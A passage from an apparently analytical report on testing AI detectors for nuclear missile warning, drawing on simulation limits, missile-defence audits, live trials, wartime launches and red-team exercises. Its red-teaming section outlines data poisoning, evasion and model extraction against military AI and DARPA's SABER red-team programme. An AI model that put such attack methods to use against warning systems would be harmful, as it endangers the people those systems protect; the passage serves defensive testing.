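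But the enemy's planners might stagger the launches, perhaps so that warheads with different flight times arrive together. If they spread the 200 launches evenly over 20 minutes, no minute contains more than about ten, and the detector never reports a raid.

If there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy would do this, the detector's recall in a real attack is

$$0.7 \times 99\% + 0.3 \times 0\% = 69.3\%.$$

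The measured score is therefore 29.7 percentage points too high, because the simulator is wrong about the enemy. More runs would not reduce this modelling error. They would reduce only the sampling error, which for $n$ independent runs has a 95 per cent margin of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{n}}.$$

| Simulated raids | Sampling error | Modelling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±2 points | 29.7 points |
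| 10,000 | ±0.2 points | 29.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.02 points | 29.7 points |

The Department of Defense manual also distinguishes random from systematic uncertainty, and notes that more samples can reduce only the random kind. In practice, the testers would not know the figure in the last column, because it depends on the 30 per cent, which nobody knows.

A second simulator would help only if its designers had made their own assumptions about timing, but they might well have relied on the same intelligence. GAO found that MDA used its threat models to design and test its defences, and as the foundation for the algorithms that distinguish warheads from decoys and debris. A mistake about how decoys tumble could therefore affect both an algorithm and its test.

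Testers can guard against a wrong assumption by varying it. In the example, they could simulate raids of 200 launches lasting anywhere from two minutes to an hour, and they would find that the detector stops working when the launches take longer than ten minutes. They wouldn't need to know the enemy's plan. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), recommends a similar approach for missile defence, using "parametric" threats whose features engineers can vary quickly.

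The developers could then add slower raids to the training data, but a detector that reports a large raid at ten launches a minute is also more likely to report one during a salvo of conventional missiles. Varying the inputs also works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. If nobody thinks to vary the decoys' motion, the decoys will move the same way in every simulated raid, even if there are a million of them.

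Synthetic data can cause another problem even if the simulated raids are realistic. If every attack in the training data comes from a simulator and every peaceful day comes from a recording, a model can get a perfect score by learning to tell simulated data from recorded data. For example, the simulated noise might be slightly too smooth, and the model might learn to treat smooth noise as the sign of an attack. It might then classify a real attack as peaceful because the readings contain real noise.

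Testers can look for this fault fairly easily by simulating peaceful days and checking whether the detector reports attacks. Developers can make the fault less likely by inserting simulated plumes into real recordings and by including simulated peaceful days in the training data, so that traces of the simulator no longer indicate an attack.

### What auditors found in missile-defence models

The Missile Defense Agency has spent years simulating missile raids, and federal auditors have published a good deal about the results. Its simulations test interceptors as well as sensors, so not all of their faults apply to a warning detector. But missile defence and nuclear warning share some satellites and radars, and testing either requires a believable simulation of an enemy raid.

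GAO's May 2018 report *Missile Defense* found that most of the capabilities MDA had recently delivered had gone through operational tests with unaccredited models. For one delivery, the test agency could not accredit eight of the most important environmental models, a group that covers such things as gravity, the atmosphere and the shape of the Earth. Models often failed to gain accreditation because MDA had not supplied the evidence, so a lack of accreditation does not show that a model was wrong.

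Other models had faults. In 2016 the test agency compared simulated radar tracks with real ones and found that some simulated radars outperformed the actual radars. This exaggerated the ability of Aegis, a mainly ship-based defence system, to fire using data from distant sensors. The simulations also included too little debris after an intercept.

In one ground test, the model of one part of the defence failed to use the raid that testers had supplied and ran a different one. The test equipment did not collect the data needed to tell whether other models had done the same. A similar fault would ruin a test of a detector that combines satellite and radar readings, because the two sets of readings would come from different simulated attacks.

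GAO reported in 2019 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated any of the threat models MDA had developed since 2004, although Pentagon policy generally required it to. Intelligence officials worried that the engineers' judgements could make the defences perform well or badly for reasons unrelated to the actual threat. GAO also cited an article in which the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that had helped with the modelling, said that modellers could come under pressure to tailor the threat to the defence that was feasible at the time.

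The situation has since improved. In May 2022, MDA and the intelligence agencies set up a permanent programme to develop threat models together, according to an update to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019). By August 2023, only a few models remained unaccredited, according to an update to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018), although GAO still lists its recommendation on accreditation as open.

DOT&E also reports faster accreditation but still found significant gaps in fiscal 2025. MDA had no accredited model of the Patriot defence system, and nobody had validated the models of debris after an intercept. DOT&E has said since 2021 that enemy missiles are developing faster than the models and targets that represent them. It also wants more realistic intercept tests, partly because they supply real-world data for checking the simulations.

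MDA had been developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole defence system, but withdrew funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. MDA's budget submission for fiscal 2027 includes a new cloud-based simulation for integration tests of its next interceptor and about $100 million more a year for modelling, according to an update to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024). It is unclear whether the new simulation would cover the whole system, as the earlier one was meant to.

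Testers already use simulation on at least one warning sensor. In April and May 2025 the Space Force ran a simulation-based operational test of the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, after an upgrade to how it classifies objects.

Congress had given MDA about $132 billion by 2018, and the agency had flight tests to check many of its models against, but it still struggled to get them accredited. Anyone simulating a large nuclear raid would have less live data, so a claim that such a simulator was fully validated would deserve a lot of suspicion.

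### The comparison with nuclear warheads

One reason to think simulation might stand in for a nuclear attack is that the United States already relies on it for its own nuclear warheads. The country stopped explosive testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests by the official count. Since then, under a programme called stockpile stewardship, the weapons laboratories have assessed ageing warheads with computer models, inspections of warheads taken from the stockpile, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

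The laboratories often express their confidence as a ratio, $M/U$. The margin $M$ is how far a part's predicted performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and $U$ is the uncertainty in that margin, so a ratio near 1 would be a reason to worry. If one stage of a warhead must deliver at least 100 units of energy to set off the next, and the models predict 130 with an uncertainty of 15, the ratio is 30/15, or 2.

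The estimate of $U$ is believable largely because of the old nuclear tests. Physicists can run a new model on a warhead that exploded decades ago and compare the prediction with what the instruments recorded. They have tuned parts of their models to match some of the more than 1,000 tests, but they can use others as a check. They also stay close to designs that worked.

Tests sometimes revealed mistakes that calculation had missed. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Repeating the calculation many times with that assumption would have given much the same answer.

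The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a design that had never had a full test. Its designers trusted it because the mechanism was simple and they had tested the important parts separately, and the bomb worked. This is good evidence that a full test is not always necessary, and it supports relying on simulation for a warning detector's simpler tasks, such as predicting where a single warhead will land.

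The comparison fails for the raid as a whole because warning networks have never recorded a nuclear raid, whereas the laboratories have records of more than 1,000 explosions. Testers therefore have nothing from which to estimate the part of $U$ that comes from the enemy's plan. An enemy, unlike uranium, can also change its behaviour to defeat the people modelling it. If it learned that American detectors relied on all the missiles coming within four minutes, it could spread them over 20. A closer comparison would be a country that had never tested a nuclear weapon and used a computer to certify a complicated new design.

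### The case for simulating anyway

Simulation can be very useful without supplying a recall figure for a real attack. DOT&E says that safety, security, cost and logistics all limit live testing. After finishing its report on the F-35 fighter in 2024, it explained that a simulator had made an adequate test possible, because pilots could face dense concentrations of enemy weapons that testers could not reproduce in open air. Testers could at least compare that simulator with a real F-35 in flight, and testers of a warning detector could likewise compare a simulation with real satellites and radars observing single launches.

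A failure in simulation is usually more informative than a success. If a detector miscounts 60 simultaneous plumes, and the plume and sensor models have been validated, it probably has a fault that needs fixing, whatever attack the enemy plans. A detector that counts all 60 correctly may still fail against a raid that nobody simulated. Simulation might have caught the Q-53 radar's trouble with mortar volleys before live firing, provided that the simulator correctly represented how the radar handles closely spaced rounds.

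Simulation also costs little enough that engineers can search for faults on a scale live testing cannot approach. They can simulate ten thousand half-hour raids, or 5,000 hours of attack, and divide the work among many computers. If one of two detectors does better in these runs across a wide range of timings, decoys and weather, a buyer has a decent reason to prefer it, even though neither score is a reliable estimate of recall.

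A simulator's physical models can keep improving in peacetime. The Department of Defense manual calls for a cycle in which engineers predict the result of a live test, run the test and refine the model. They could predict what each satellite and radar will record during a scheduled missile launch, then compare the predictions with the readings. After enough launches, they could reliably estimate the errors in the plume, trajectory and sensor models, at least for the missiles and conditions observed, but they would still have to guess the enemy's plan.

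## Can live trials and wartime launches stand in for an attack?

Live launches give testers recordings of real missiles. These recordings come from announced missile tests and space launches, staged trials with target missiles, and conventional attacks. In a war, the enemy decides how to attack, so testers do not have to guess the plan.

### Announced launches

There were about 260 orbital launch attempts in 2024, and several countries test long-range missiles every year. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the launch area and the expected impact area. Testers can compare a detector's output with this information.

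Such launches are a good test of whether a detector notices a launch and how well it predicts where a missile will land. They can reveal only false alarms on the other judgements, because none of the launches is an attack. Testers can also use other harmless events. The main American warning satellites record thousands of events a year that are unrelated to missiles, including fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*.

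Actual intercontinental missiles fly much less often. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists two test launches of the American Minuteman from which MDA collected data in fiscal 2025. At two a year, it would take 150 years to observe the 300 launches needed to show that a detector misses no more than about 1 per cent. Foreign tests and space launches shorten that time only to the extent that they resemble the missiles an enemy would fire. A large space rocket often burns for eight or nine minutes, roughly twice as long as an intercontinental missile, so a satellite has more time to detect it.

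### Trials with target missiles

In a staged trial, testers launch a target built to resemble an enemy missile, and they can choose its path and decoys. The best-known American series tests the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, whose interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to stop a few long-range missiles heading for the United States.

Twelve of the 20 publicly announced intercept attempts succeeded between October 1999 and December 2023, when the latest test apparently took place. Other tallies may differ by one, depending on how they count a 2007 test in which the target failed. The success rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 per cent. The last four attempts all succeeded, but four successes alone would show only that the rate is above 47 per cent. Engineers also changed the interceptor during this period, so the 20 attempts did not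 all test the same design.

The Missile Defense Agency reported a higher success rate of 82 per cent, or 92 intercepts in 112 attempts, in a 2021 fact sheet. That figure covers all its programmes since 2001, including defences against shorter-range missiles, so it is a poor measure of the homeland system.

Neither figure measures how well the sensors give warning. In a failed test in December 2010, the interceptor missed even though all the sensors performed as planned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present*. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* explains that in the first successful test, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target, so the hit did not show that the system's own sensors could have done it.

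The trials are also heavily scripted. Crews know roughly when the target will fly, because the range has to clear ships and aircraft first. There is usually only one target. The 2019 test was the first to fire two interceptors, but both targeted a single missile from the Marshall Islands, Wasserbly reported in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In 2023 the target was an intermediate-range missile launched from a cargo plane, according to Janes. DOT&E credits the system only with defending against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

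Jim Syring, then MDA's director, defended the 2017 test as a realistic copy of a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. He may have been right about a single missile from a small nuclear power, but a large raid would be a very different threat.

Tests of regional defences involve more targets, but still few. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024 describes a Navy trial in October 2023 against two short-range ballistic missiles and two drones imitating cruise missiles. It was then the largest test of its kind in the Indo-Pacific region. Six months later, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night.

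A trial can also come long after the equipment enters service. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon installed a new long-range radar at Clear, Alaska, in late 2021, although nobody had verified that it could direct interceptors. The radar first tracked a live target representing an intercontinental missile on 23 June 2025, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. One success in one attempt shows only that the success rate is above 5 per cent. Engineers knew more than this because the radar also tracks satellites, but satellites are not surrounded by decoys meant to hide them.

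### What warning crews have seen in war

In January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American troops at Al Asad air base in Iraq. Warning satellites detected the launches, and the missiles were in the air for about seven minutes, according to The National (2024). A defence official quoted by SpaceNews said the network had detected them "well in advance", though the warning can't have been longer than the flight itself.

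The attack of 13 April 2024 was far larger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* gives approximate totals of 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. An alarm sounded for each new track, and a crew of about six checked its path before passing it on, with two people verifying each track. An operations centre then worked out which sites were at risk and phoned to warn them. The crews expected an attack because Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli air strike, but they did not know when.

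Iran attacked again on 1 October with about 200 ballistic missiles. By then the Space Force had changed its software and training, removed some bottlenecks in its data systems, and shortened the scripts its staff followed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* quotes a major who said that warning times and data quality were much better than in April. Ayre (2026) reports in *Seconds Matter*, an article published by the Space Force, that processing time fell by more than 38 per cent.

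Suppose a crew originally needed ten seconds per track. It could handle 30 tracks in five minutes, and cutting the time per track by 38 per cent would raise that to about 48. But a crew facing 200 tracks in the same five minutes would still fall behind, which is one reason to want more automation. It is hard to credit the 38 per cent reduction to the software alone, because the crews, the training and the mix of weapons had changed too.

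The Space Force has not published how many missiles its network missed or counted twice, or how many false warnings it sent. The major implied that the data had been worse in April but did not say how. Calculating recall would also require a separate count of what Iran launched, perhaps from Israeli radars and wreckage, because the network's records do not include the missiles it missed.

Public information about Russian launches at Ukraine is even less useful for this purpose. In August 2024 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia had fired 9,590 missiles since February 2022, including about 1,300 Iskander-M short-range ballistic missiles or their North Korean equivalents. The United States has not published how many of these its satellites detected.

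Two incidents from that war involved the judgements that are hardest to make from sensor data, namely who fired a missile and whether its warhead is nuclear. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, and early news reports blamed Russia. NATO and Polish officials soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and President Biden cited its trajectory as a reason to doubt that it came from Russia. In November 2024 Russia attacked the city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The missile carried none on this occasion, and Russia had notified Washington about half an hour before the launch, so American officers did not have to judge from sensor readings alone.

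The war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026 added many more launches. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) quotes General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, who said the network was detecting Iranian launches and passing on the information in real time, but he gave no error rates.

The table shows which of the five judgements each source of evidence tests.

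| Evidence | Launch | Threat to defended territory | Large raid | Nuclear | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced launches | Yes | Landing point only | No | No | No |
| Interceptor trials | Yes | Yes, with a staged threat | Very few targets | No | No |
| Al Asad, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Small salvo | No | Little |
| Missile in Poland, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Iranian attacks, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, conventional | No | Little, as Iran had promised to retaliate |
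| Oreshnik, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, but Russia gave notice | Little |
| Iran war, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with radars under attack | No | Little |

The "nuclear" column is almost empty because every missile was conventional, so a detector that labelled every missile conventional would have been right every time. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by two specialists at the National Defense University, argues that what happens at the end of a missile's track makes a strike unambiguously nuclear. American satellites carry sensors that can recognise a nuclear explosion, but they can confirm an attack only after a warhead has gone off.

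### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The Army designed it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. It has missed an attack and has also raised false alarms that killed people. In both cases, wartime conditions differed from those its designers had planned for.

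On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot battery did not fire because its software made a tiny rounding error in measuring time, which grew the longer the computer ran. GAO found that after 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, so the radar searched for the Scud more than 600 metres from its actual position. The designers had not expected a battery to run for that long without a restart.

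Tests had already revealed a risk of false alarms. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades studying Patriot crews, wrote that in operational tests in the 1980s and 1990s, the software sometimes misclassified what the radar was tracking. In his account, developers did not fully fix the problem, and instructors did not teach crews about it. The newest version of the missile had mixed results in its own operational test in 2002.

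On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the jet's descent fit the rules for identifying one. A British inquiry found that those rules were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might fire.

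The inquiry also found that the aircraft's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query to show that it was friendly, had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

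Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar because his instruments indicated that it was targeting him, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's display had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. In his account, the crew did not intend to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could.

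The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, published a summary of its investigation in January 2005. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed intercepts and one probable. Even if the probable intercept is counted, nine out of nine by itself shows only that the success rate is above about 72 per cent.

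The board identified three main failings:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly. Training exercises had repeatedly shown the same fault, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot crews had a poor picture of the wider air battle, because the various sensors and command posts did not reliably share tracks or match them up.
- The system was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust its software. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

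The automatic design made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to examine each track. But in the war, about 60 Patriot batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If every flight had carried the same risk, a test with 200 friendly flights would have had about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and testers would have needed about 60,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance. They could have found it much sooner by testing harder conditions, such as an aircraft flying towards an airfield with its transponder off, past a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters.

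In peacetime, a warning detector would see mostly harmless events and the occasional missile test, but in an attack it might suddenly see hundreds of real threats. Testers therefore can't assume that thresholds chosen for peacetime will suit an attack.

Mistakes in crowded skies have continued. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine wrote that most people blamed a Patriot missile, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, so it is too early to blame Patriot's software.

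### Are warning systems now well tested?

Recent wars have given warning crews far more experience than they had a decade ago. Grim reports in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* that by July 2025 the Space Force's missile warning unit had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. MDA studied how its defences performed in real events, and DOT&E says the analysis was highly valuable in improving software and deciding what to include in later tests.

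The October 2024 attack also involved about 200 missiles, as in the earlier example, so modern warning systems have now handled a mass launch. In some respects it was a harder test than a nuclear raid. Iran's medium-range missiles burn for less time than intercontinental ones and reach Israel in about 12 minutes, so the network has less time to detect them and give warning.

But 200 missiles in one attack are not 200 independent trials, because they share the weather, the satellites' positions and the attacker's methods. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

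$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for any two missiles. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then 200 missiles are worth only about ten independent ones. A detector that caught all 200 might still miss around a quarter of the missiles in another attack, whereas 200 independent successes would put the limit at 1.5 per cent. For the judgement that a large raid is under way, each attack counts as a single trial however many missiles it contains.

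A nuclear raid could also be much larger. Pentagon leaders looking at Iran's attacks expect that China or Russia could launch far more missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*. The number of objects might grow even faster. If 200 intercontinental missiles each released three warheads and ten decoys, a satellite would detect about as many plumes as in October 2024, but the radars would have to sort through 2,600 objects.

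A nuclear attacker would probably also use more severe countermeasures. Whiting has described persistent jamming of GPS and satellite communications in recent conflicts. Such jamming can delay a warning but does not blind an infrared sensor. A nuclear power could try to dazzle the satellites or explode a warhead at high altitude, and no recent war has involved either.

Recent wars also have not tested how a detector would handle missiles from an unexpected place. Iran's missiles came from known territory at a time of open hostility, so a model trained on those attacks might rely too much on the launch site. Submarine missile tests would help reveal that fault, but they usually involve only a few missiles at a time.

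Early-warning sensors have been attacked in war. On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran hit an AN/FPS-132, a large early-warning radar in Qatar. The United States uses the same model to watch for intercontinental missiles. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that satellite images show damage to at least one of the radar's three faces. Iran claimed to have destroyed it, but The Aviationist (2026) cautioned that images could not establish the full damage or whether the radar still worked.

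Breaking Defense's *Epic Fury highlighted Space Force needs for distributed ops, EW sites* (2026) quotes a Space Force general who said the Iran war was the first in which an enemy had targeted and destroyed the service's equipment. Defense One's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (2026) reports that Iran was never a substantial threat to American satellites in orbit. The war therefore provided some evidence about losing radars but almost none about losing satellites, and a raid intended to disarm the United States might well begin by attacking both.

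Testers could still use that limited evidence by replaying recordings of the 2024 attacks, cutting off data from a radar or satellite halfway through, and checking whether the detector still counts the missiles correctly. The result would depend on which sensors the testers cut off and when, but the plumes, clouds and noise would be real.

In wartime so far, crews have also checked the tracks before sending warnings, so a correct warning does not show that the software would have been right alone. The software has changed too. U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes a newer, more automated ground system. A learned detector would need its own record, which developers could build by running it alongside the crews and saving its answers before anyone corrected them.

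With such records, testers could check how well a detector trained on earlier wars works in a new one. They could train it only on recordings made before 2026, then test it on recordings of the war that began that February, which involved different tactics and damaged radars. A large drop in performance would be a strong reason not to trust the detector in a nuclear attack, which would probably differ even more from the training data. Similar performance would be the best live evidence yet that it could recognise a large conventional attack it had not trained on, although the test would still involve the same country's missiles and no nuclear warheads.

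## What do red-team exercises show about the model and its operators?

A nuclear enemy might plan its attack to fool a particular piece of American software, which Iran probably did not do in its missile attacks. Testers can imitate such an enemy with a red team, a group that plays the adversary to find a system's weaknesses.

### From planning to report

The National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorized to imitate an enemy's attack. The team aims to improve security by demonstrating both the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cites this definition.

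The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a companion to Manual 5000.101, sets out the steps for testing military systems. A working group first assesses the risks to the mission, using the latest threat intelligence, and reviews known weaknesses. Testers then run cooperative tests, such as penetration tests, and adversarial tests under more realistic conditions. They check whether trained operators and cyber defenders can prevent an attack, limit its effects and recover. Afterwards the group reviews the weaknesses, recommends fixes and reports the results, including whether the testing was adequate.

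Testers must repeat the cooperative tests for later acquisition decisions, but whether they repeat the adversarial ones depends on how the Pentagon is buying the system. A retrained warning detector might therefore reach its next approval without a new adversarial test.

### Why failed attacks do not give a failure rate

If a red team makes a detector fail even once, it has shown that the detector has a weakness, at least in that version and under those conditions.

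A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the $3/n$ rule limits the enemy's chance of success to 1 per cent only if the attempts are a random sample of what the enemy would do. They are not, because the team tried what it knew how to do in the time available, while an enemy would look for whatever works best.

Suppose that one of 1,000 possible methods of attack always works and the others never do. A red team that tries 300 of them at random has a 70 per cent chance of missing the one that works, and an enemy who finds it will succeed every time.

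More formally, let $s(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds, $R$ the attacks the red team tried and $E$ the attacks open to the enemy. If the enemy can do everything the red team did, then

$$\max_{a \in E} s(a) \ \ge\ \max_{a \in R} s(a).$$

The system is at least as vulnerable as the red team's best result shows. If every attempt fails, this lower limit stays at zero, where it was before the exercise.

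Comparing the findings of two red teams can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Say one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the weaknesses that the first team found. If it also found half of all weaknesses, its 15 imply a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five. Biologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both teams find the easy ones and neither finds the hard ones, the estimate is too low.

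A red team's success also needs some scrutiny. Testers may have had access to the model's internal workings that an enemy would lack, in which case the weakness is real but an enemy may be unable to exploit it. A red team can look for false alarms using recordings of real peacetime data, but to make the detector miss a nuclear attack, it has to use a simulated one. If the simulator represents the sensors badly, the detector may miss the attack because the simulated data is inaccurate.

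### Attacks on the model

Manual 5000.101 extends live-fire testing of systems that contain AI to include attacks on the model and its data. The table shortens the Department of Defense definitions and lists the question each one raises for a warning detector.

| Term | Definition in the manual | Question for a warning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a model | Could anyone alter the recordings or simulations without the developers noticing? |
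| Evasion | Deliberately deceiving a system so that it fails at its job or gives inaccurate results | Could deception cause a false alarm or a missed attack? |
| Interrogation | Querying a system to obtain information or responses | Who can query the detector, and what could they learn? |
| Extraction | Using AI to retrieve specific information or features from data | Could an enemy obtain a working copy? |

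The definition of extraction is odd because it describes ordinary data analysis. Security researchers normally use the word to mean copying a model, or recovering its training data, by studying its outputs. Testers should probably follow that usage, since an enemy with a copy of the detector could experiment on it in private indefinitely.

A poisoned model may behave normally on ordinary data, so a good test score is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the training set. Testers also need records of where each recording came from and who could change it. If the set includes simulated raids, they would have to examine the simulator as well.

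### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon is still developing ways to attack its own AI. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a red team that can serve as an example for testing AI on the battlefield. Researchers had shown by 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, but they have usually tested such attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. As a result, DARPA says, the operational security risks "remain largely unknown".

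The programme is due to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning and nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, followed by similar exercises against drones and a final stage for writing up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. A warning network is vulnerable in the same places, and a communications fault caused the false alerts of June 1980.

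DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that red teams will receive different amounts of information about the system they are attacking. Organisers can then compare what a well-informed enemy and a poorly informed one could do. Testers could usefully copy this design for a warning detector.

Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract under the programme. DARPA does not appear to have published results yet.

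For a different project, the Pentagon reported that a red-teaming exercise found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" in language models for military medicine (Nextgov, *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*, 2025). More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*).

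The 800 findings average about four per participant, but the reports do not give the number of attempts, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. Some findings may be duplicates or harmless, and 400 participants might have found more. The exercise gave developers a long list of things to check, but it has little direct bearing on nuclear warning, which relies on quite different data.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

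A red team that finds a serious weakness may not be allowed to exploit it. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that was required by Congress and involved 13,500 service members. In the game, set in 2007, an American blue force faced a red force that most people took to represent Iraq or Iran.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes how Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general commanding the red force, struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft and sent out speedboats full of explosives. They overwhelmed the opposing fleet's defences and sank 19 ships in five or ten minutes.

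The controllers then refloated the fleet. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. When the landing began, the controllers forbade the red force to fire at the transport aircraft and told it to place its air defences in the open, where the blue force could destroy them.

According to Van Riper's account in the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Red was not allowed to start attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. He also reported that from 29 July Red followed the exercise director's instructions instead of Van Riper's orders, and that the controllers increasingly scripted the fighting to produce the result they wanted.

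Van Riper's comments on missile defence are the most relevant to a warning network. He wrote that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from blue's success at it. Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. The simulation was also tied to real-world systems. Censors have blacked out part of that passage, but it appears that the red force could launch ballistic missiles only in set periods of the day and had to give notice. If the blue crews knew about those periods, the exercise could not test how they handled a surprise.

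After the red force won, analysts found a fault in the simulation that had prevented the blue force from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles and concluded that the blue force would have lost only one fewer ship. The red force's victory therefore remained good evidence of a weakness, at least in the simulated fleet.

Blue's later victory was worth much less as evidence. If the controllers would have ensured that the blue force won whether or not its methods were sound, then

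$$\frac{P(\text{blue wins} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{blue wins} \mid \text{unsound})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

and the victory gave nobody a reason to change their mind about the methods.

U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date, although it admitted in its final report that the end state had been scripted. Zenko thinks accounts based only on Van Riper's view are misleading, because Congress's demands and the troops' schedule made some of the problems inevitable. He also points out that the blue commander, B. B. Bell, said he had learned a great deal from losing his fleet, and later helped set up at least 20 red teams.

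Few people outside the exercise could judge for themselves. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and received no feedback. The National Security Archive (2024) records that a request to declassify the report took eleven years.

A red team testing a warning detector could not safely interfere with the live network, since the country depends on it, so the team would have to attack a copy. Its report should list this and every other restriction on the test. If the team was not allowed to attack the link between the satellites and the detector, the absence of successful attacks on that link is not evidence that it is secure.

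### When attacks are rare

Red teams can test the crew as well as the software, but the crew knows it is in an exercise. According to *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 article in War on the Rocks, planners script nuclear exercises months in advance. The scenarios usually begin with political tension that leads to a higher state of alert, so the staff are already expecting the simulated missiles when they arrive.

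On an ordinary shift, nobody expects an attack. The same article describes how two radar operators in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft on the morning of 7 December 1941 and reported them to headquarters. Headquarters told the operators that the aircraft were friendly, so the warning failed even though the radar and its operators had worked.

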